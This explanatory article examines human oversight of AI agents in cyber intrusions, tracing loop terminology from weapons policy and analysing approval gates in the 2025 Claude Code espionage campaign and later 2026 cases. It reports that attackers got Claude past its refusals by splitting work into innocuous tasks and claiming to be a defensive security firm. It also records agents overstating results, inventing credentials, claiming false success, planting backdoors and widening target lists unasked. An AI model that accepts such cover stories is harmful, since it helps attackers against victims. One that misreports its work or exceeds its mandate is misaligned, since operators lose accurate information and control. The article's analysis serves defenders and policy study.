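# Human-on-the-loop control in AI-assisted intrusion operations

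## What it means for a person to be on the loop

In human-on-the-loop control, a machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The phrase became common in writing about drones and missiles, and people now also apply it to computer intrusions carried out by AI agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a new instruction for each. The operator, the person who directs the agents, may be a criminal, a spy working for a state, or a security tester hired by the network's owner to look for weaknesses.

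Typically, the operator picks the targets and approves a few steps, and the agents do the rest. Whether this amounts to control depends on which steps the operator approves, what they know when approving them, and whether an order to stop would arrive in time. The terms for discussing these questions long predate AI agents, and professionals who use them disagree about whether they are useful.

### In, on and out of the loop

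A person is on the loop when they supervise a system that acts on its own and can intervene in what it does. A person in the loop must approve a given action before the system takes it. When humans are out of the loop, no one approves or supervises the system's actions while it runs.

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a cycle of measurement and correction. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a person in the cycle and those without. This division had no category for a person who mostly watches. Research on supervisory control addressed that case by studying machines that run themselves for short periods while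 a person monitors them and occasionally steps in. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how the operator's control of remote undersea vehicles varied with the degree of automation.

The idea of a person on the loop first appeared in factory management. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should read only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and bad results. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control, Dekker and Woods describe how this "management by exception" reached control rooms in the 1970s, where a computer took over the assistant's job.

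By 2009 US Air Force planners expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as drones came to react faster than any pilot. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined both terms, along with "out of the loop", in language that lawyers still quote. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is too limited to make a practical difference, a qualification that matters a good deal for hacking.

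Two days later the US Department of Defense issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, compared the terms in the two documents and found that they do not quite match. The directive's definition of "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons under human supervision, as does the 2023 update's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses*, Cowen and Williams (2021) place a user with complete control to start or stop the automation *in* the loop, while a user on the loop controls only the planning. So a person with a working stop button is on the loop by one definition and in it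 by another. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained that people still routinely conflate the official categories too.

### Approval gates and vetoes

It is more dependable to sort these arrangements by what happens when the operator says nothing. At an approval gate, the agents wait until the operator says yes or no, so silence stops the action. A veto is the operator's power to halt or reverse an action that otherwise goes ahead, so silence lets it proceed. An operator who falls asleep at a gate therefore delays the work, while one who falls asleep holding a veto has no control until they wake up.

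A ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Dekker and Woods reproduce, puts approval and veto at adjacent levels. At level five the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level six the supervisor has a limited time to object before the machine goes ahead. At higher levels the machine acts and then reports (level seven), reports only if asked (eight), reports if it decides to (nine), or ignores the supervisor altogether (ten). An operator who starts the agents in the evening and reads their logs at breakfast is at around level seven or eight, and cannot veto anything the agents finished overnight.

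A Cold War case shows how much a gate can do. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp describe a Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile strike, although his computers showed one and rated the data as highly reliable. There was no strike. In their account, the warning would go no further unless he passed it on, so he did not have to halt a launch already under way.

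Holding a veto is more demanding. Dekker and Woods prepared working controllers, pilots and dispatchers for a planned system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions. They then gave the group invented incidents to resolve together, including communication failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. The controllers faced a double bind. Early intervention was hard to justify because little had gone wrong yet and stepping in reduced airspace capacity and added to their workload, but waiting meant taking over a situation that might already be deteriorating. Automatic alerts did not solve the problem, because someone has to set the threshold, and the alert typically comes too early or too late.

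The system in that experiment did not yet exist, so the results cannot show how often controllers would have failed in practice. But the same difficulty arises outside aviation. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the process was doing. They often let problems grow because they were unsure whether stepping in would interfere with the automatic correction. Someone holding a veto over hacking agents has to make the same judgment when something odd happens on the victim's network, deciding whether the agents are coping with it before intervening.

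Cowen and Williams prefer "management by consent", a gate that requires a person's approval, to management by exception, because having to decide keeps people engaged. This preference does not apply when there is almost no time to decide. Even with a gate, an operator can approve an action without reviewing it.

### Which loop?

Even a clear answer about gates and vetoes applies to only one decision at a time. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the best path to intercept it. The human is in the loop for the decision to release the weapon at that aircraft, but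 out of it for the choice of path.

Suppose an operator tells the agents to break into a particular company, and the agents then decide by themselves which machines to enter and which passwords to try. A human is in the loop for the choice of victim but not for the later choices. Somebody describing the operation can therefore make it sound supervised or autonomous by choosing which of these decisions to mention.

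Several defense writers would therefore drop the language. Providence objects that officials who promise a human in the loop seldom say which loop they mean, and that the phrase fits the person around the machine's task when planners should start from the human task. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the terms mislead by "falsely implying continuous human oversight" that even conventional weapons do not have. His example is the Phalanx, a gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. In that mode, nobody approves the individual shots, and human judgment is limited to authorizing the system and deciding to switch it to automatic. Horowitz adds that nobody could overrule a future missile with AI targeting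 after launch.

Horowitz would rather speak of human judgment and responsibility. The directive requires "appropriate levels" of judgment and deliberately does not mention a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version, which also exempted cyber weapons, did not mention one either. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, still wrongly describes the directive as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements.

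The critics do not agree on a replacement. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, favors "meaningful human control". Horowitz reports that the US government has consistently opposed that phrase because many existing guided weapons would not meet that standard.

Writers who still use the term "loop" mostly accept that it is vague and ask for more precision. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean*, a British training card made with the defence ministry's laboratory, keeps the existing terms, adds "over", "beside" and "after" the loop, and tells users to specify which they mean. It also warns that one label may not fit a whole operation, because a person's involvement can change during it. Jensen and Sharp treat the loop as a place people can return to, and they want weapons to have a command path through which a person can take back a decision. In the second part of their essay, Annett and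 Giordano use the loop to model where human decision-making erodes.

The critics are right that the label describes a whole operation poorly. Their substitute, "judgment before the use of force", suits a missile, which is in the air briefly and leaves its pilot one real decision. But an intrusion can last for days and offers many points at which a person could step in, and the substitute leaves out nearly all of them. The old terms are still useful when applied to single steps.

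### How an intrusion runs

Most intrusions pass through similar stages, though attackers skip some and repeat others. Attackers begin with reconnaissance, learning what systems the target has and where those systems look weak. They then break in, perhaps through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The break-in rarely gives them enough access, so they gain more rights on the system (privilege escalation). They move to other systems in the same network (lateral movement), looking for whatever they came for, and copy data out of the victim's systems (exfiltration). At this point, spies usually try to leave unnoticed or stay hidden, criminals often announce themselves and demand money, and authorized testers write a report for the client.

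When agents do this work, an orchestrator usually sits between them and the operator. It may be ordinary software or a lead agent, and it splits the operation into tasks, assigns them to agents and tracks progress, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that ran on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent systems in general, describes the software around the model as the place where developers put the orchestration logic, the limits on what agents may do, the means of observing them and the control points. A person therefore has to build an approval gate or switch it on. The operator deals mainly with the orchestrator, giving it a goal and getting back a summary of what many agents did, much as Taylor's manager got his summaries from the assistant.

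Many intrusions that people call "on the loop" combine a few human approvals with long stretches in which agents work without them. The operator is in the loop when approving a transition, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. Between approvals, a human is on the loop only if someone is following events and could halt them. Often nobody is, so "on the loop" may not describe any part of the operation.

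### Four conditions for effective control

Knowing where the gates are still leaves open what they are worth. For the loop terms, as DiNapoli complains, it makes no difference whether the person is awake or asleep at the switch. He cites a stricter standard from Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, who holds that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed and accountable person has enough time to deliberate. Accountability has little purchase on a criminal who means never to answer for anything. The other elements carry over to intrusions, along with the power to intervene that defines a supervisor in the first place. An operator has effective control over an action when four conditions hold:

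1. The operator has accurate information about the action and its likely effects.
2. The operator has enough time to consider it.
3. The operator is competent to judge it.
4. The operator can stop or reverse it.

Information is the condition that agents affect most directly, because they supply it. Annett and Giordano describe how AI systems filter and rank what a commander sees before a decision, then report the results afterward. An error can persist through this whole process without being checked against an independent source. Hacking is especially exposed to this problem because the operator cannot physically inspect the victim's server. If an agent wrongly reports that a stolen password works, the operator approves the next step based on that error.

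The Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is the extreme case of an operator having little time. A person certifies each target, but a former operator whom DiNapoli quotes describes the job as pressing a button that authorizes the weapon to track and destroy, near the limit of what people can react to. Attention can also run short. Human Rights Watch and IHRC asked in 2013 whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment, a question the directive left open.

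An operator's competence depends partly on the equipment. When the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy blamed the crew, whose failings included not knowing their systems well enough. DiNapoli recounts that accident investigators found the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made those errors more likely. Control had accidentally shifted from one station to another, and the crew became confused. A further worry for hackers is that agents let people attempt intrusions they could not carry out by hand, and someone who could not do the work may be poorly placed to judge a proposed next step.

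The fourth condition is where a supervisor's position is most often weaker than it looks. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Kobi Leins doubts that being on the loop would let anyone pause, reflect, question and stop a running machine. An operator in an intrusion may be able to shut down every agent in a second, but that does not undo what the agents have already done, such as sending data out of the victim's network.

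The four conditions are harder to meet for a veto than for a gate. A gate meets the fourth automatically, because the operator only has to refuse, and the operator can usually take as long as the risk of discovery allows. The operator still has to know and understand enough to refuse for a reason. A veto requires all four conditions to hold at once, before the action is complete.

Control in this sense is the operator's command of the agents, and it need not protect the victim. The weapons debate can blur command and protection because the person in that debate is supposed to safeguard others. DiNapoli, drawing on work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, lists several roles for humans in automated decisions, including protecting the dignity of the people affected. An extortionist does not have that role in mind, and meeting all four conditions gets him exactly the theft he wanted. If he meets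 none of them, he may do less harm, because the agents blunder and the defenders notice, or much more, because the agents wreck systems he would have left alone. Command and protection mostly coincide only in authorized testing, because the client sets the scope, meaning which systems the tester may touch and which actions the tester may take.

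## The approval gates in the 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on companies and governments. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The main public record is Anthropic's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic also posted a shorter summary under the same title.

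Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins, which VentureBeat puts at four.

The attackers first built a framework in which Claude, as the orchestrator, handed small technical tasks to other instances of Claude, which ran ordinary open-source security tools. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for a security firm running defensive tests, and Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse harmful work, complied. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the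 framework was the hardest part and that people did it. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

### Who did what in each phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. The table combines its report with what Klein and a colleague, Logan Graham, later said about the campaign.

| Phase | What the agents did alone | What the operator chose or approved | What the operator saw |
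|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Setup and choice of target | Almost nothing | The target, and the cover story for Claude | Nothing from the agents yet |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and looked for weak points, on several targets at once | Whether to go on to the next step, according to Klein and Graham | A summary of what the agents had found |
| 3. Finding and exploiting a flaw | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit; after approval, broke in and explored | Use of the exploit to break in | A report with findings and recommendations |
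| 4. Stolen credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials, tried them on internal systems and mapped the network | Use of the credentials, or perhaps only access to the most sensitive systems | The stolen credentials |
| 5. Data collection | Searched databases, extracted and sorted data, created a backdoor account | The final exfiltration targets | Findings, recommendations and a summary report |
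| 6. Documentation | Kept running records of the whole attack | No approval described | The records, which another operator could use to take over |

The approvals were gates because the agents waited for an answer. Klein told CyberScoop that after listing a target's systems, Claude did not start the next step until a person had reviewed the list. Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave Congress a similar account in December 2025. In his prepared statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he wrote that the models "still requested approval" before moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation, before using stolen credentials, and for final decisions about exfiltration.

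The accounts differ slightly on when the first gate came. Klein and Graham describe a review straight after reconnaissance, before the agents began testing for weaknesses. In the worked example in Anthropic's report, the agents go from mapping the target to a finished, tested exploit before the operator appears. There may have been two reviews, or only one that the company's staff described loosely.

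It is also unclear what made the agents stop. Anthropic writes that the framework's own logic "managed phase transitions" and moved through the phases autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with a person approving the transitions. Most likely, the software advanced the phases itself but waited for human approval at certain points. But Graham's wording would also fit a model that paused for approval on its own, which would be much less reliable because there would be no gate whenever the model failed to pause.

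Technology Magazine (2026) quotes examples Klein gave The Wall Street Journal of what operators told Claude at the gates. They would say "Yes, continue" or "Don't continue", or object, "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Operators therefore refused or pushed back at least some of the time, but Anthropic has not published how often. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how much the approvals affected the campaign.

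### Where "four to six decision points" comes from

Most retellings of the campaign say that humans made four to six decisions and AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The first figure comes from one sentence in Anthropic's summary, which puts human intervention at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report does not contain the figure, and neither document lists the points. The choice of target and Graham's three approvals make four, and a separate review after reconnaissance would make five. Anthropic thinks the group later handed its access to other teams, and deciding to do that could be the sixth, but this is guesswork.

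Later accounts dropped the "perhaps" from Anthropic's estimate of four to six decision points per hacking campaign. VentureBeat reported "just four to six decision points per campaign", and *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated network defense, states the number as fact. *BlueSTAR* also omits "per hacking campaign", so its sentence reads as if people made four to six decisions across all thirty targets. But Anthropic's full report describes operators as starting "campaigns" by entering a target, so the figure most likely applies to one target at a time. Thirty intrusions that all ran their full course would then have taken 120 to 180 decisions. The real total was probably lower, since most attempts failed.

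The 80 to 90 percent figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic bases it on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity, but does not give the calculation. It is also unclear what the figure is a share of. The full report applies it to "tactical work" and then puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", while the summary applies it to the campaign. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was a share of the tasks, and that the rest consisted of operators reviewing Claude's output and directing the models. If so, the figure excludes the work of building the framework. His preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

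### The two timed examples

Anthropic gives timings for two stretches of work. In the first, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The agents scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, and reported their findings. The operator read the findings and recommendations and approved the exploitation. The agents then broke in and began to explore the network.

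In the second example, the theft of a database, the agents worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator worked only after the agents had extracted the data, sorted it by sensitivity and intelligence value, and written a summary.

The operator's review time makes up about 1 to 14 percent of the combined working time, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. If short reviews went with short runs, the share is about 3 to 5 percent, well below the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic attributes to people overall. Either the operators did substantial work outside these reviews, or the two figures measure different things. An operator who is busy for ten minutes in four hours has time to handle other targets.

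Anthropic labels both sequences as examples and does not say whether the ranges come from one intrusion or several. It also does not explain how it timed the operator. Presumably it could see when Claude delivered a report and when the next instruction arrived, but the operator might have spent only part of that interval reading the report.

### What the approvals still controlled

The agents tested the exploit before the operator saw the report on it. Anthropic describes a "callback" test, in which the attacked system contacts a server that the attackers control, proving that the flaw is real. The victim's system had therefore already acted on the attackers' instructions once before anyone approved an attack on it. The operator could still refuse to let the agents use the exploit to get a foothold in the network, which was a substantial decision because the theft depended on that foothold.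 But a refusal could not undo the test or erase any trace it had left for the defenders to find.

The same test also gave the operator better information for the remaining decision. A successful callback is good evidence that an exploit works, and the operator could in principle confirm the callback from the server's records without relying on the agents. If the approval gate had come before the test, the operator would have had to decide more with less evidence.

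Anthropic describes the next gate in two ways. In its overview, operators authorized the "use of harvested credentials for lateral movement", which sounds like a check on every move to another system. In its account of the phase itself, however, operators gave a general authorization, and the agents then gathered passwords and certificates, tried them on internal systems and worked out which credentials gave access to which systems. People only reviewed the credentials and approved access to "particularly sensitive systems". An agent has to log in with a password to test it, so on this second description the agents were already getting into other systems while the operator was deciding about a few of them. Anthropic does not say who decided which systems counted as particularly sensitive, and if the agents did, they also decided when to ask for approval.

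The last gate was probably the weakest. In the database example, the agents logged in with stolen credentials, mapped the database, extracted password data and account details, and identified the accounts with the most privileges. They then created a backdoor account for later access and downloaded the complete results to what Anthropic calls a "local system". The operator approved the "final exfiltration targets" only after the agents had sorted and summarized the results. Anthropic does not report any approval for the backdoor. An operator who read the summary and decided to take nothing would still have left a way into the victim's network, perhaps unintentionally.

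Anthropic does not say whether the "local system" belonged to the victim or the attackers, so it is unclear how much the approval controlled. If it was the victim's, the data was still inside the network and the operator was deciding whether it would leave. If it was the attackers', they had already stolen the data and the operator was choosing what to keep. Anthropic's overview mentions final decisions about exfiltration "scope and retention", which fits either reading.

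MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, takes the first view. Its entry on the campaign treats the local copies as staging, meaning the attackers gathered the data in one place before sending it out. However, all the techniques in the entry have the same single citation, and the details match Anthropic's report, so the entry interprets the published account and adds no new evidence.

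Some data had probably left the victim's network before the operator approved exfiltration, even if most of the download was still inside. Anthropic noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and concluded that the model was analyzing stolen information. Claude does not run on the victim's computers, so whatever it read must have left the network. In the database example, the agents parsed the data before the operator approved anything.

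### Why people had to check the agents' findings

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Graham said in his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models sometimes claimed to have succeeded when they had not.

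Some of these errors show up without anyone checking for them. When an agent tries a made-up password, the login fails, and a defender might notice the attempt. But filing a public document as a secret causes no failure, so somebody who knows the subject has to read the document and recognize that it is worthless. The longer that takes, the more work the agents may build on it.

In 2025, Anthropic concluded that the attackers needed to validate every claimed result carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham said that the checking took up the operators' time and made the operation less effective. Neither explains how the operators checked the results. The timings, five to twenty minutes, are long enough to read a summary of a database theft and ask a question or two, but hardly long enough to verify several hours of work. The operators may have done the real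 checking at another time or outside Claude, or they may have accepted many results without verifying them.

Besides the summaries, operators had structured files that Claude kept throughout the campaign. These recorded the services it had discovered, the credentials it had taken and the progress of each attack, and operators could use them to resume work after an interruption. Because Claude wrote both the files and the summaries, the same false entry could appear in both. Klein says operators also asked Claude whether it was sure, but this has the same weakness because the answer comes from the system that made the error.

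### "Largely executed without human intervention"

Anthropic believes the campaign was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", or "without substantial human intervention" in the summary's wording. Its staff qualified this claim in person. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points to progress". Klein told CyberScoop that the company had called the attack "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because it still needed an operator.

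The phrase is defensible if "executed" refers to the labor, because at the peak the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, and nobody could have approved them one by one. It is misleading as a description of who made the decisions. People chose every target and, by Anthropic's account, approved the step from scouting a network to breaking into it.

Anthropic adds to the confusion by contrasting the campaign with an extortion case from earlier in 2025, in which it says humans were "very much in the loop". By the usual definition, GTG-1002's operators were also in the loop whenever the agents stopped for approval, though less often than the humans in the extortion case.

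It is less certain whether anyone was *on* the loop between approvals. According to CyberScoop, usage logs showed the group working mostly from nine to six and not at weekends, which is part of Anthropic's case for placing it in China. If those logs recorded the agents' activity as well as the operators' typing, the agents ran mainly when someone was at work and could have stopped them. Nothing published shows that anyone was watching, and the agents made several requests per second, too many for a person to follow in detail.

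Politicians and vendors have given different accounts of the human role. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described an "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" operation, which is roughly accurate. Three weeks later, Josh Brecheen, one of the congressmen behind that request, told the hearing that such attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, a security vendor's account of later Anthropic research, says the human "only set direction" and omits the approvals.

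### Doubts about the evidence

Outside researchers had to take most of Anthropic's account on trust. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that let other organizations look for the same attacker on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist who goes by djnn objected that little of the report was verifiable and that Anthropic had not named the tools, said what information the attackers took, or explained how a response team might recognize an AI agent in its network. The Stack adds that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had published indicators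 with its claim that a suspected Chinese group was using language models. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

Anthropic has responded that it shared the indicators privately. Klein told CyberScoop that they went to technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements, and that the company did not want to release them to the general public. Graham said in his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI labs. Private sharing addresses the complaint that defenders received nothing, but it does not help people without access to the indicators check Anthropic's account.

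Some critics doubted the campaign's autonomy. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time while frustrating everybody else. Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation, given how few of the attacks succeeded. Later events have weakened Tentler's doubt as a general claim about what models can do. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach that, according to *BlueSTAR*, an AI agent system carried out from end to end. But that breach doesn't establish how humans and AI divided the work in September 2025. There is no real dispute that the techniques were ordinary, since Graham conceded that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new ones.

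Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, as The Stack reports. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motive for publishing and gives no reason to think any particular finding false. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting secrecy would probably have built something in-house rather than use a closely monitored American model, and she suspected that the attackers wanted to be seen. If she is right, the campaign may be a poor guide to how state hackers normally divide their work with agents.

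Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the criticism most relevant to human control. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out in a post quoted by CyberScoop that outsiders still did not know "how often humans had to intervene", where the model had hallucinated or how reliable its output was. Publishing indicators of compromise would not have answered her, because they can help confirm that a break-in happened and which tools the attackers used, but not who approved it. Showing that would require records of what the operators typed and what Claude did next. Anthropic has not published those records, so everything publicly known about the gates rests on the company's reading of its own logs.

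Anthropic's summary first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Technology Magazine was still printing the original figure in January.

Anthropic can see only what happens in Claude, so its logs may miss some of the operators' work. It acknowledges this limited visibility when it argues that other companies' models are probably open to the same misuse. If an operator tried a password by hand or discussed a target with a superior, that would not appear in the logs. The estimate of human effort would then be too low, and the share credited to AI could be too high. Some refusals would also be hard to spot, because an operator can stop an intrusion at a gate by never replying, which might look the same in the logs as losing interest.

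## Choosing targets, authorizing exploitation and escalating privileges

GTG-1002's operators named each target and then approved the break-in and the use of stolen credentials. In 2026 many attackers kept fewer of these decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that every class of attacker it investigated now works roughly as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic writes that people stayed in the loop by "setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration", and does not mention them approving exploitation or the use of credentials. The sentence summarizes many cases, so the omission may mean little, but several cases from 2026 are consistent with it.

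If nobody reviews the later steps, human control depends more on the earlier decisions. The choice of target determines which flaws the agents can look for, and the flaw they use determines which credentials they can reach first.

### Choosing targets

An operator needs to know who owns the systems, what is worth taking and who will investigate afterward to choose a victim well. Agents can do most of this research and can list a victim's exposed systems much faster than a person can. But the choice of victim also determines whose data is at risk, which police force or government may respond, and whether a server crash is a nuisance or cuts off an ambulance service. Operators rarely reconsider any of this when approving later steps, because by then they are looking at a flaw in a system already on the list.

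Naming an organization, as GTG-1002's operators did, is the most specific way to choose a target, but the attack can still affect people nobody named. The main targets of a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 were Ukrainian officials and the makers of military drones. To reach some of them, the attackers compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and other guests' traffic also went to the attackers' servers.

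Some operators choose a category of target and leave software to find the members. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of files that attackers' AI tools left behind, describes a probably French-speaking operator with a list of 9,180 internet hosts. The hosts belonged to unrelated companies and individuals around the world, and Talos concluded that they had little in common except being reachable and seeming to run certain web software. The operator's tools collected information from 54 of them. Looking up the owners of all the hosts at a minute each would have taken about 150 hours, so if the operator ever learned who the victims were, it was probably after the theft.

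GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha, let its agents extend the list of targets. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic counts roughly fifty organizations among the group's targets. The operators started reconnaissance by giving the agents sectors to scan. The agents looked up exposed systems there, checked them for known weaknesses and saved the results in memory that persisted between sessions. Each round's findings added targets for the next. The operators had therefore approved a way of growing the list, and after a few rounds it could include organizations that none of them had considered.

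People still selected targets, but later in the process. The agents' workflows reached governments and companies around the world, but Anthropic reports that the operators did hands-on work only against victims inside China. It also reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. If both are accurate, the agents took those records in an intrusion that no operator was working on directly.

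A campaign against Taiwan, reported by the security company Dream, raised the same question about who chose the victims. Codekeeper quotes Cris Thomas of the software security firm Semgrep, who doubted that the attack was fully autonomous because someone still picked the target and set the objective. That is a fair point about the campaign's starting point. But according to Illumio's *The Automated AI Attack Has Arrived*, the attackers' framework went on to scan government IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and more than seven energy companies, and a person who chose "Taiwan" need not have chosen any of those. (In another case, which Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated, an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek found its own targets.)

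*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, gives the most detailed account of a target list growing too large for its owner to manage. One man in Taiwan aimed 12 agents at hundreds of organizations in eleven countries, including banks, universities, emergency services and military systems. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) adds that in Thailand the agents selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. Across all the countries, they got data or access at about ten organizations.

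The operator had told the agents not to bother him, so he had no say when they judged a Honduran military base to be out of scope and passed over it. Acronis treats this as a missed opportunity, but that is a guess about what he wanted, since a cautious criminal might be glad to leave a foreign army alone. Wrongly dropped targets are harder to catch than wrongly added ones because they appear in the logs but not in the results, and Acronis found that the agents at times produced more output than one person could handle.

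He kept one kind of control, apparently by accident, because the agents could not communicate with each other and he had to paste one agent's output into another by hand. Each transfer worked as an approval gate, though he could paste text without reading it.

### Authorizing exploitation

Before approving an exploit, an operator needs to know whether the flaw is real, whether the attempt could crash the system and whether defenders are likely to notice. In the BOSSAI case, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response center, but The Hacker News notes that the flaw did not exist.

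Agents can find a flaw, write the exploit and test it, and where they test it affects how much control the operator's approval provides. GTG-1002's agents tested on the victim's own system before the operator saw anything. When GTG-10007's agents looked for new flaws in network appliances, they tested their exploits on copies of the product in the group's lab. An operator who reads the results of a lab test can still refuse before the victim is involved. However, the test shows only that the exploit works on the lab's copy, and the victim may have a different version or have fixed the flaw.

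Approval for exploitation can cover one target, one type of vulnerability or a whole campaign. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation described in Anthropic's report, used all three scopes of approval.

In the loop Anthropic calls "human-directed", the operator kept a scope file for each target. Agents searched that target for weaknesses and exploited them, and the workflow re-tested their findings before adding them to a report and moving on to the next target. The operator therefore chose whom to attack before anyone knew which flaws the agents would find. GTG-1002's operators had much more information because they decided after the test.

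The same operation later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It had found one method that worked and repeated it against all of them with slight changes. An operator who approves a method can study it carefully once instead of thirty times, but does not review the differences between victims. A technique that does no damage on one server may crash another, and the agents have to use their own judgment when they adapt the method to each victim.

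GTG-50020 also ran a testing platform on which agents attacked web applications without human supervision. The operator had enabled exploitation against live systems, so the agents looked for flaws and exploited them in the same workflow, with no pause in which anyone could have refused. Since the same operation used a scope file elsewhere, the operator probably chose to run this job without an approval step.

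Approving each target better protects against attacking the wrong victim, while approving each type of vulnerability better protects against a reckless method. An operator concerned about both risks needs both kinds of approval. Approving a whole campaign protects against neither risk unless the operator writes limits into the approval.

#### An operator who cannot judge the proposal

All of this assumes that the operator understands what the agents propose. In 2026, a man who mostly did not understand their proposals breached at least 14 companies using stolen copies of Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's agent Codex. He ran them on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner downloaded his working directory and passed it to researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 recovered sessions,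 including everything he typed.

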